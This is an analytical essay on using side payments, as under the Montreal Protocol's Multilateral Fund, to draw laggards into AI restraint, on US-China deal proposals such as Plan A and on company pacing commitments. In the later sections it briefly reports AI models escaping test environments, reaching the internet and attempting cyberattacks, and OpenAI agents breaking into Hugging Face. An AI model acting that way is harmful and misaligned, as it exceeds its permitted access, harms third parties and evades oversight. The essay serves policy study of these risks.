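The offer worked quickly. Before the meeting ended, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend joining. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, reports that a year later the members welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the fund to $200 million, which used half of the extra $80 million. India joined in 1992. Making part of the budget conditional protected the donors, who would pay the full amount only if more countries joined, and showed the countries outside that money was set aside for them.

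### What the fund pays for

UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) requires the fund to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is what a country spends beyond what it would have spent without the treaty. It is "agreed" once the fund's committee accepts it.

Suppose a factory that makes refrigerators with CFCs has to switch to a substitute. The figures are invented, but the categories come from the list the members adopted in London.

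| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New machinery | $2.0 million |
| Patents and retraining | $0.3 million |
| More expensive refrigerant, for a two-year transition | $0.6 million |
| Savings from the new process over the same two years | −$0.4 million |
| Incremental cost | $2.5 million |

The fund would pay the $2.5 million. If the owner also spent $1 million on making more refrigerators, the fund wouldn't pay for that, because the treaty didn't require it. Under the rules, the committee must also choose the most cost-effective option and cover higher running costs only for a limited time.

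A payment calculated like this leaves the factory about as well off as it would have been without the treaty. In the earlier bargaining example, this is like paying the laggard only its minimum. The recipient country gains instead from a healthier ozone layer, newer technology and continued trade with members, which is one reason the fund has been cheap.

### Protection for the recipients

Donors and recipients control the money jointly. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. Biermann (1996) calls this equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries.

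The London terms also addressed the danger that donors would stop paying once the recipients had joined. A developing country that couldn't comply because of inadequate funding or technology transfer could notify the other members, who then couldn't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the problem. The recipients also received money well before their first limit on CFCs took effect in July 1999. An AI laggard that doubted the leader's promises would want similar terms.

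### What the money has achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by June 2026 the fund had approved $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. It puts the production and consumption phased out since 1991 at 510,094 tonnes, weighting each tonne by how much ozone the chemical destroys compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. The fund had paid out about $3.9 billion by the end of 2025, or roughly $7,600 per weighted tonne, though some of the money went to other work. Developing countries have officially phased out CFCs and halons, and the fund expects that by 2030 they will also eliminate HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs.

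### How much did the payments matter?

The payments were only one of several causes. The rich countries also had strong reasons of their own to act. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make and sell the replacements. Scott Barrett, whose book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) develops a theory of why a few environmental treaties succeed and most fail, calls these starting conditions "unusually favorable" in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009).

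American companies had another motive, according to DeSombre. They expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. They also gained from the fund, because recipients spent much of the money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from rich countries.

Substitutes for CFCs mattered too, but they were partly a result of the treaty. The American chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and began again only in 1986, during the treaty negotiations. Many cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Companies developed them anyway because the treaty guaranteed customers, and American taxes on CFCs then narrowed the price gap.

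The trade restrictions and the payments supported each other. Few developing countries could make the chemicals, so the fund had to persuade only a handful of producing countries to join. Once they had, countries that relied on imports had almost no suppliers outside the protocol.

No evidence fully isolates the effect of the payments. The timing suggests they mattered, since China and India rejected the treaty without a fund and joined soon after it got one. But the trade restrictions were also tightening. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders in January 1990 and stop exporting them to outsiders in January 1993. They were also drawing up a list of products, such as refrigerators, that they would no longer buy from outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to its shrinking export market and the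 promised payments.

The best evidence comes from interviews with Chinese officials. Zhao and Ortolano report in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the ministries agreed not to sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. The State Planning Commission had opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and skills to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry had argued for joining because Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs would otherwise lose their export markets. China also imported about 40% of its CFCs in 1991, so it was more exposed to the trade restrictions than DeSombre's account suggests.

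The interviews show that China made money a condition of joining, but not that it would have stayed out permanently without the money. A government that thinks others will pay has a strong reason to hold out, even if it would eventually join for less. At least 20 developing countries, including Brazil, had already joined by the London meeting, although some may have expected a fund to follow. Payments probably made the most difference with countries that could make the chemicals themselves.

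Funding was not enough to get China to ratify new restrictions when it doubted the substitutes. A decade after joining the Montreal Protocol, China still hadn't ratified later amendments restricting methyl bromide, a pesticide, even though it couldn't receive further funding for methyl bromide projects until it did. Zhao and Ortolano explain that rich countries had alternatives for almost all agricultural uses, but China wanted to test them in its own soil and climate. The Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification.

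### Late payments and inflated claims

By the end of 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their contributions to the fund, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some experts thought that donors had lost interest once developing countries had ratified the treaty. By June 1995, according to Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995), India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. An AI laggard would fear a more severe version of this, in which the leader stops paying once the laggard has signed.

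The recipients also exploited the arrangement. They could legally increase production during the grace period, and they expected the fund to pay for closing or converting the extra capacity later. In the factory example, a country could open a second refrigerator factory, profit from it for several years and then collect another $2.5 million. Producing more could also raise a country's future limit, because the first freeze capped consumption at its 1995 to 1997 average. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. That year its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65% above.

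The executive committee gradually closed these loopholes. It refused to pay for converting or closing plants built after August 1995, and it paid for other plants only after a country showed that its overall consumption was falling. It also began funding whole industries instead of single projects, and it tied each year's payment to that year's cuts. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that funding whole industries was far more effective, because a country could no longer take money for one factory while expanding another. China met its freeze on CFCs on time and its freeze on halons early.

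DeSombre warned in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to give up the chemicals, or demand ever more money to do so. China was then making about 90% of the world's halons, and Malaysia had said it would delay its phase-out until more funding arrived. But the demands stayed manageable. In 2025, the Multilateral Fund approved about $138 million in new funding (*2025*, 2025), which after inflation is only slightly more than the first budget's average of $53 million a year.

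The most serious known breach came after 2010, the final deadline for developing countries to stop making CFCs. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, rose after about 2012. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, a finding cited in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022). Nobody had reported this production to the treaty's secretariat. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

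Foam had long been a weak point. Zhao and Ortolano found that in the 1990s more than 1,000 small Chinese foam makers had received nothing from the fund, and that many didn't know about it or the requirement to cut CFCs. Paying a government doesn't automatically change what every company in the country does, and an AI agreement would have the same problem if it had to cover many small developers.

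Scientists could detect China's CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air in neighbouring countries, so China couldn't prevent the discovery by refusing inspections. AI has no equivalent, since satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. Even with this evidence, locating the source took about seven years, far longer than any current lead in AI.

### What could a similar fund for AI pay for?

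O'Keefe's proposed chip club would share benefits partly to offset the cost of regulation, and a fund could do this well. If a safety standard required a developer to spend $20 million on testing and $30 million on protecting its model weights, an auditor could check the bills and the fund could reimburse the $50 million. This might persuade countries to join if they want useful AI but don't expect to lead in it.

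Working out what to pay a country for giving up its chance of winning would be much harder. In the worked example from earlier sections, racing is worth 17.5 to a laggard with a 25% chance of winning, but it would be worth 28 if that chance were 40%. No invoice could show which figure was right, and the laggard would have an incentive to claim the higher one.

The fund sometimes pays for closures. IGSD's *China and Montreal Protocol team up for fast climate protection* reports that the fund agreed to cover China's costs of closing and dismantling its HCFC factories, including $95 million for the first stage. China could still make refrigerators with other chemicals, and closing the factories didn't leave it vulnerable to the countries that paid. A laggard paid to shut down its frontier AI programme might have no substitute that gave it the same security.

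Donor countries under the Montreal Protocol also wanted the recipients to have the new technology. A Chinese refrigerator without CFCs protects Americans too, so the parties could safely promise in London to transfer the best substitutes on favourable terms. An AI leader couldn't safely share its chips or training methods, because they might help the laggard overtake it. The closest equivalent to the CFC substitutes would be methods for testing and controlling AI systems, provided that they didn't also make the systems much more capable.

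A single holdout could also do more damage in an AI race. If India had stayed out of the ozone treaty, every tonne that other countries cut would still have helped. One capable AI developer outside the agreement could win the race, or cause a catastrophe that harmed everyone, so each potential holdout has more bargaining power than India had.

To avoid rewarding threats, a leader could copy the fund's cut-off date and pay a laggard only for closing data centres that existed before the leader announced the offer, so that nobody gained by building more. But the laggard could still threaten to start a new programme later, and it might hide some of its existing computing power. The leader would also have to keep paying for as long as it wanted restraint, whereas the ozone fund can usually stop paying once a factory has switched to a substitute.

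A fund would be most useful if the limits slowed every developer equally. Suppose a safety test costs $30 million and delays each new model by three months. If only the laggard has to run the test, it falls three months further behind, and nobody knows how much money would make up for that. If the leader has to run it too, the gap stays about the same, and the fund mainly has to cover the $30 million.

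## Could the American lead be traded for a deal with China?

Before limiting AI, the United States and China would have to decide something like which country will end up ahead in it. The negotiators of the ozone treaty didn't have to decide that about refrigerators. The main proposals for a US-China deal differ most in what happens to the American lead.

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It calls for a "verified slowdown," according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States lets China see its research and gives it enough time to catch up, and both countries open their data centres to each other's inspectors. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for."

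*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes going further by halting advanced development until it can proceed safely, while leaving people free to use today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, thinks it might be better than his own plan.

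Amodei wants both countries to slow down while the United States keeps its lead. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the two countries must pace development. Anthropic also supports tight export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese developers have come close to American models only through talent, loopholes in those controls and large-scale distillation.

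| | Plan A | Halt on advanced training | Amodei's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives | Its research secrets, and time for China to catch up | Further advanced training and, in time, its lead | Some speed, but no chips |
| What China gives | Its research secrets, and access for inspectors | Further advanced training, and checks on its chips | Some speed, from behind |
| Who ends up ahead | The two are roughly level | Neither, once China reaches the same ceiling | The United States |
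| What happens on breach | Each side can destroy the other's computing power | The other side could resume training | The United States still has more chips |

Plan A is close to the equal split in the earlier worked example, which was worth 45 to each side. China would gain 27.5 from that split, since it could expect only 17.5 from racing. The United States would get 7.5 less than it could expect from racing, so it would want such a deal only if it thought a race was more dangerous, or its own lead less secure, than the example assumes.

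Amodei's position resembles the deal that freezes the American lead. That deal is worth only slightly more to China than a race, so China would be tempted to cheat. A halt is harder to value because it postpones the prize. If China used the time to build up its chip industry, the race would restart on more even terms.

### How Plan A would account for the chips

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but isn't one of its listed authors, explains the inspection scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The American and Chinese governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did.

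Inspectors would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. The owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls whitesites, where the other country could install monitoring equipment and send auditors. The equipment would take a year or two to get ready. That is at least as long as the highest estimates of the current American lead, so the US government would have to start work on it well before making an offer.

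The remaining 1.5% could power a secret project. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is still about six times the estimated capacity of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia today. Replying to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up of objections by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the plan's defenders add that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because monitors would watch how customers used them.

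The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. One reader objected that China would gain even if the project failed, because the deal would still have slowed America. But China would have slowed its own public projects too, and it would risk losing the deal.

The worked example suggests that China could expect to lose by cheating. A secret project that was certain to win a race with a 30% risk of catastrophe would be worth 70 to China, or 25 more than its half of the deal. If the project had a 10% chance of success, the expected gain would be 2.5. China would lose 27.5 if it were caught and the race resumed, so a detection chance of just over 9% would be enough to deter it.

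The same threat does little to keep the United States in the deal at first. Until China has nearly caught up, the United States gains more from racing than from the deal, so it would lose nothing by leaving. China therefore has the most reason to fear an American exit early on, and any penalty for leaving has to be harsher than a return to the race.

Plan A would also have companies publish their model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Outsiders could then check safety claims, but a secret project could use the same information. To limit that benefit, the plan aims to hold back improvements in algorithms and get most of its progress from adding chips, which a secret project lacks.

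A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this would be enough, because researchers might publish a method for making superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted legal restrictions on sharing such research. Another commenter objected that if only the two governments knew of the method, each could use it in secret and neither could trust the other not to.

### Why the slowdown has a deadline

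From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, confine them to secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going more slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States let the second expire in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The hidden chips are another reason to hurry, since the AI Futures Project calculates that they could produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also keep reducing the amount of hardware a cheater needed to hide.

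The two countries would also have to worry about each other's economic growth. If both economies started at the same size and the American one grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Equal limits on AI models would then do little to reassure the Chinese government. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so negotiators would have to divide up industrial growth as well as computing power.

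### Mutually assured compute destruction

Chips would pile up during the slowdown while the limits held back their use. If the deal collapsed, either country could advance AI much faster than it could have at the start. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who already expects disaster. If fast AI progress is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds almost nothing to the danger. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual and the risk at 10%, the stockpile could make the risk much higher.

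Suppose the risk without a deal is 10%, a lasting deal lowers it to 2%, and a deal that collapses raises it to 40%. The deal would then reduce the overall risk only if its chance of collapsing was below about 21%.

Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the computing power the other has gained since signing the deal. The United States might put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and its chips might stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. The United States would have similar control over Chinese chips. A country that broke the deal would lose its new hardware and would probably destroy the other's in return. This is a harsher version of Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips abroad as a deposit. It also gives the United States a reason to stay in the deal that it would not have if breaking it only meant a return to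 racing.

Mowshowitz calls this a version of an earlier idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* for a situation in which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They think sabotage would be relatively easy. Under Plan A, the two governments would build the means of destruction into the agreement, so neither would need to rely on spies, hackers or missiles.

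The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' chips. China could equally fear that an erratic American president would use the power in an unrelated dispute. The first worry seems reasonable while American companies own most of the world's advanced computing power, and it would remain reasonable until China caught up in its use of AI.

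Another objection in the critique is that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, since radar can detect incoming missiles. Experts would probably disagree over evidence that a rival was about to lose control of an AI system or was secretly building a dangerous one. A government might therefore hesitate over a real violation or respond to an imaginary one.

### Which side needs the deal more?

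Kokotajlo argues that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, but this helps Washington only if Beijing expects to fall behind. The critic isn't sure whether the American lead will grow or shrink, whether it would be enough for the United States to dominate, or whether Beijing would foresee this. Each doubt makes China less likely to accept invasive inspections to catch up.

Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these terms are the most likely to win over Beijing but also the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

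Friedman is right about the two extremes, but some deals between them could suit both sides. In the worked example, these are the deals that give the leader between about 58% and 81% of the total, and Plan A offers it only about 50%. The United States might, for example, keep a higher cap on computing power that fell to China's level over ten years. But a share such as 62% of the benefits of superintelligence is hard to define, and the two governments could spend a long time arguing about what it means.

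Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China won't sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that Beijing has more to fear from having no deal. The Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) also argues that Washington has the leverage.

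A threat like this also changes what the United States would accept. If it cut China's chance of winning from 25% to 10%, the smallest share China would accept would fall from 19% to 8%. But racing would now be worth 63 to the United States, and the smallest share it would accept would rise from 58% to 70%. The United States would then accept an equal deal only if it thought racing carried at least a 50% risk of catastrophe. Throttling is therefore better suited to winning a deal that keeps America ahead than one that lets China catch up, unless American leaders want the second kind of deal for other reasons.

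China may also distrust arms control with a stronger rival. When the Townhall columnist remarked to a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken over ten years to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

The inspections could be as unpopular in Washington as the loss of the lead. The critique's objection is that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people did with AI, since private use would be limited to a small share of the world's chips and to fairly weak models. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He added that the plan could still work if it allowed much more private use.

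### Who would settle disputes?

Plan A describes in detail how each country would check the other's chips, but says much less about how the two would agree on what to forbid. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want a ban, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too.

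According to the critique, this isn't much of a deal. Countries usually sign agreements to get an alternative to a contest of strength, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute system. This deal lacks one, and the critique suggests that the gap would probably be hard to fill, because a tiebreaking vote that suited one country would be unacceptable to the other.

Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks open research and mutual compute destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came up. The critic replied that the lack of a procedure for disputes also makes the deal harder to sign, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite danger, putting the country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, to avoid an AI takeover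 that still seems vague and uncertain.

The critic's argument is stronger, mainly because the plan puts so much at stake. Governments can handle a trade dispute imperfectly because the penalties are small. Plan A needs a penalty harsher than a verbal protest but milder than the destruction of both countries' data centres, such as a temporary cut in the offender's computing cap.

### Pausing first to show good faith

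*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, December 2026) sets out the order in which the AI Futures Project would proceed. The group wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China." Negotiators would then try very hard to get Plan A or Plan S. If they failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The United States would also look for ways to slow China down, an approach the group calls Plan B.

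Lifland's reason is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He reads Amodei as thinking the right choices at home could be enough. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

Patell and Guest's test favors a pause over a gift as a signal of American intentions. A United States that wanted to dominate China would be reluctant to give up months of its lead, so a long pause would be fairly good evidence that it didn't want to. A pause of a few weeks would be much weaker evidence, because even a United States that wanted to dominate China could easily accept one.

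The objection is that the United States would be making a concession before it got anything in return. A rival that saw the leader stop could delay talks, use the pause to narrow the gap, and negotiate later from a stronger position. The think tank IFP is among those who would rather strengthen the lead first. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States "more time and leverage."

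Whether the gamble makes sense depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. Suppose a pause lowers the American chance of winning from 75% to 65%, and a deal is impossible without one. If racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the pause is a mistake, because even an equal deal is worth less to the United States than racing now. At a 50% risk, racing now is worth 37.5, an equal deal is worth 45, and racing after a failed pause is worth 32.5, so a pause is worthwhile if it has at least a 40% chance of leading to a deal. If the pause also slows China, because China depends on American models, and the American chance of winning falls only to 70%, a 25% chance of a deal is enough.

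These figures leave out any safety work done during the pause, which would make pausing more attractive. They also assume that every American developer stops. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic expected a laboratory that paused alone to fall behind without making AI much safer. Anthropic thought a pause would be worthwhile if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify that they had. The AI Futures Project would have the United States stop before those conditions were met, in the hope of bringing them about.

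### What the two governments have agreed

The governments have so far agreed to talk. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. If AI stays on that agenda, Beijing will find it easier to ask for concessions such as lower tariffs or access to chips in return for restraint.

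Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to use that month's AI talks to send a serious signal, arguing that a deal would need mutual self-interest but not trust. Other experts had thought a slowdown agreement unlikely, and Forlini said both leaders seemed uninterested. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

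ChinaTechNews quotes both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue is about AI in general, but President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence." China's State Council referred to AI instead, but otherwise described the same arrangement. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

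The State Council's statement is the clearest official guide to what China has accepted. It commits Beijing to exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI" and to setting up the incident channel, which is far less than letting American auditors into Chinese data centres. Two days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing appears to want talks, but nothing in these statements suggests that it wants to slow down or sees itself as the side that needs a deal.

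Chinese and American scholars have gone further than their governments. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. They have also published reports on terminology, which any treaty would need.

The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. Goldstein and Salib describe recent cases in which unreleased models at American companies broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. If such a model attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. If Beijing judged wrongly under a treaty with mutual compute destruction, both countries could lose their data centres.

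## Can leading companies bring rivals along without a treaty?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk, so for now any restraint has to come from the companies or from domestic laws. A leading company can try to get rivals to accept restraint in three ways. It can adopt a safety practice and hope that staff and customers demand the same of other companies, promise to slow down if its rivals do, or ask for government rules that bind it as well as its rivals.

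Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, drew on all three in September. He had become convinced that AI was starting to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations' computers during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have.
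2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei, who opposes a full pause, wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm that they did. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

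### What embedded evaluators can and can't do

Embedded evaluators, such as staff from the testing organization METR, would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development, and a rival has little reason to match a slowdown it can't confirm.

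His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to enforce a promise, but a weaker one to relying on them for information. A company that wants to know whether a rival has slowed down mainly needs an honest report. It can get one only if the evaluators are free to tell outsiders what they find, and under a voluntary scheme each company negotiates those terms for itself.

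### Setting an example

Amodei calls his strategy for influencing other companies a "Race to the Top". It relies on Anthropic publishing its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and on recruits putting pressure on the firms they turn down. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. He accepts that a lead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

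Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is a good trade. He argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, it induces others to join both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the field gains a lot of speed and too little safety. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei would reply that a company in second place has less influence, but neither has measured how much less.

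Mowshowitz also worries, though less, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruiting.

The best evidence that a leading company's example can influence rivals is how quickly OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's first step. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman posted that embedded evaluators were "a great idea" and that OpenAI would have them too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). But OpenAI later confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Altman's promise may therefore owe as much to those talks as to Anthropic's example.

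Accepting evaluators also burdens a company much less than slowing down does. Even Anthropic has only partly committed to slowing down. Parekh notes that its voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

### "We will slow if you do"

A leader that slows down unconditionally may reward its rivals for racing. Suppose two evenly matched companies are competing for a prize worth 100. As in the earlier example, the risk is 30% if both race and 10% if neither does. If only one slows down, assume the risk is 20% and the slower company's chance of winning falls to 25%.

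| | Worth to company A | Worth to company B |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 35 | 35 |
| A slows, B races | 20 | 60 |
| Both slow | 45 | 45 |

If A slows down regardless of what B does, B does better by racing, which gives it 60 instead of 45. But if A can see what B is doing and slows only when B does, B gets 45 by slowing and 35 by racing, so it slows.

Anthropic has come close to making this promise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay from Anthropic's research institute, in which the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It added that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

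A conditional promise doesn't make anybody go first. If every company promises to slow once the others have, all of them can keep racing without breaking their word. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. A common start date would help, but the companies would need an agreement to choose one.

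OpenAI has also endorsed a shared pace. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the company paused its training, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei about pacing and welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. OpenAI later proposed agreed limits on superintelligence, which goes further, but like Anthropic's promise, the proposal depends on others joining.

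### "We may relax if you don't"

Company safety frameworks have instead let developers loosen their safeguards when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a careless rival had already created a serious risk, but it would say so and press the US government to regulate.

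A clause like this can also deter a rival. Suppose that in the example both companies are being careful and B considers speeding up. B would get 60 if A stayed careful but only 35 if A relaxed too, so it will hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A would relax. A clause saying only that A "may" relax might be too vague to persuade B of this.

If deterrence fails, though, using the clause makes things worse. A would be tempted to relax because its own prospects would rise from 20 to 35, but the risk of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 30%. OpenAI's promised check on overall danger is meant to prevent this. But the risk one company adds looks smaller once another developer has released something dangerous, so the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for the rest.

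When evidence about rivals is poor, a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards only once it has proof of a rival's carelessness is safer than one that requires it to slow only once it has proof that others have slowed. Under the former, the company keeps its safeguards while it waits for proof, whereas under the latter it keeps racing. This holds provided that the company doesn't treat rumours as proof.

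A promise to slow down if every rival does and a clause that lets a company relax if any rival is careless both work less well as the number of rivals grows. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to be careful, all four will be careful only 41% of the time. The promise would take effect in those cases, and the clause would apply in the other 59%.

### When can companies pace without an agreement?

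Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves without government involvement. In their model, each company chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

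In a pattern of behaviour called the pacing profile, a company that is behind always races. The company in front races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then halts until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety research does. If they are level but far beyond the threshold, they may race.

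Pacing forever from the threshold is at least as good for two level companies as racing forever when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

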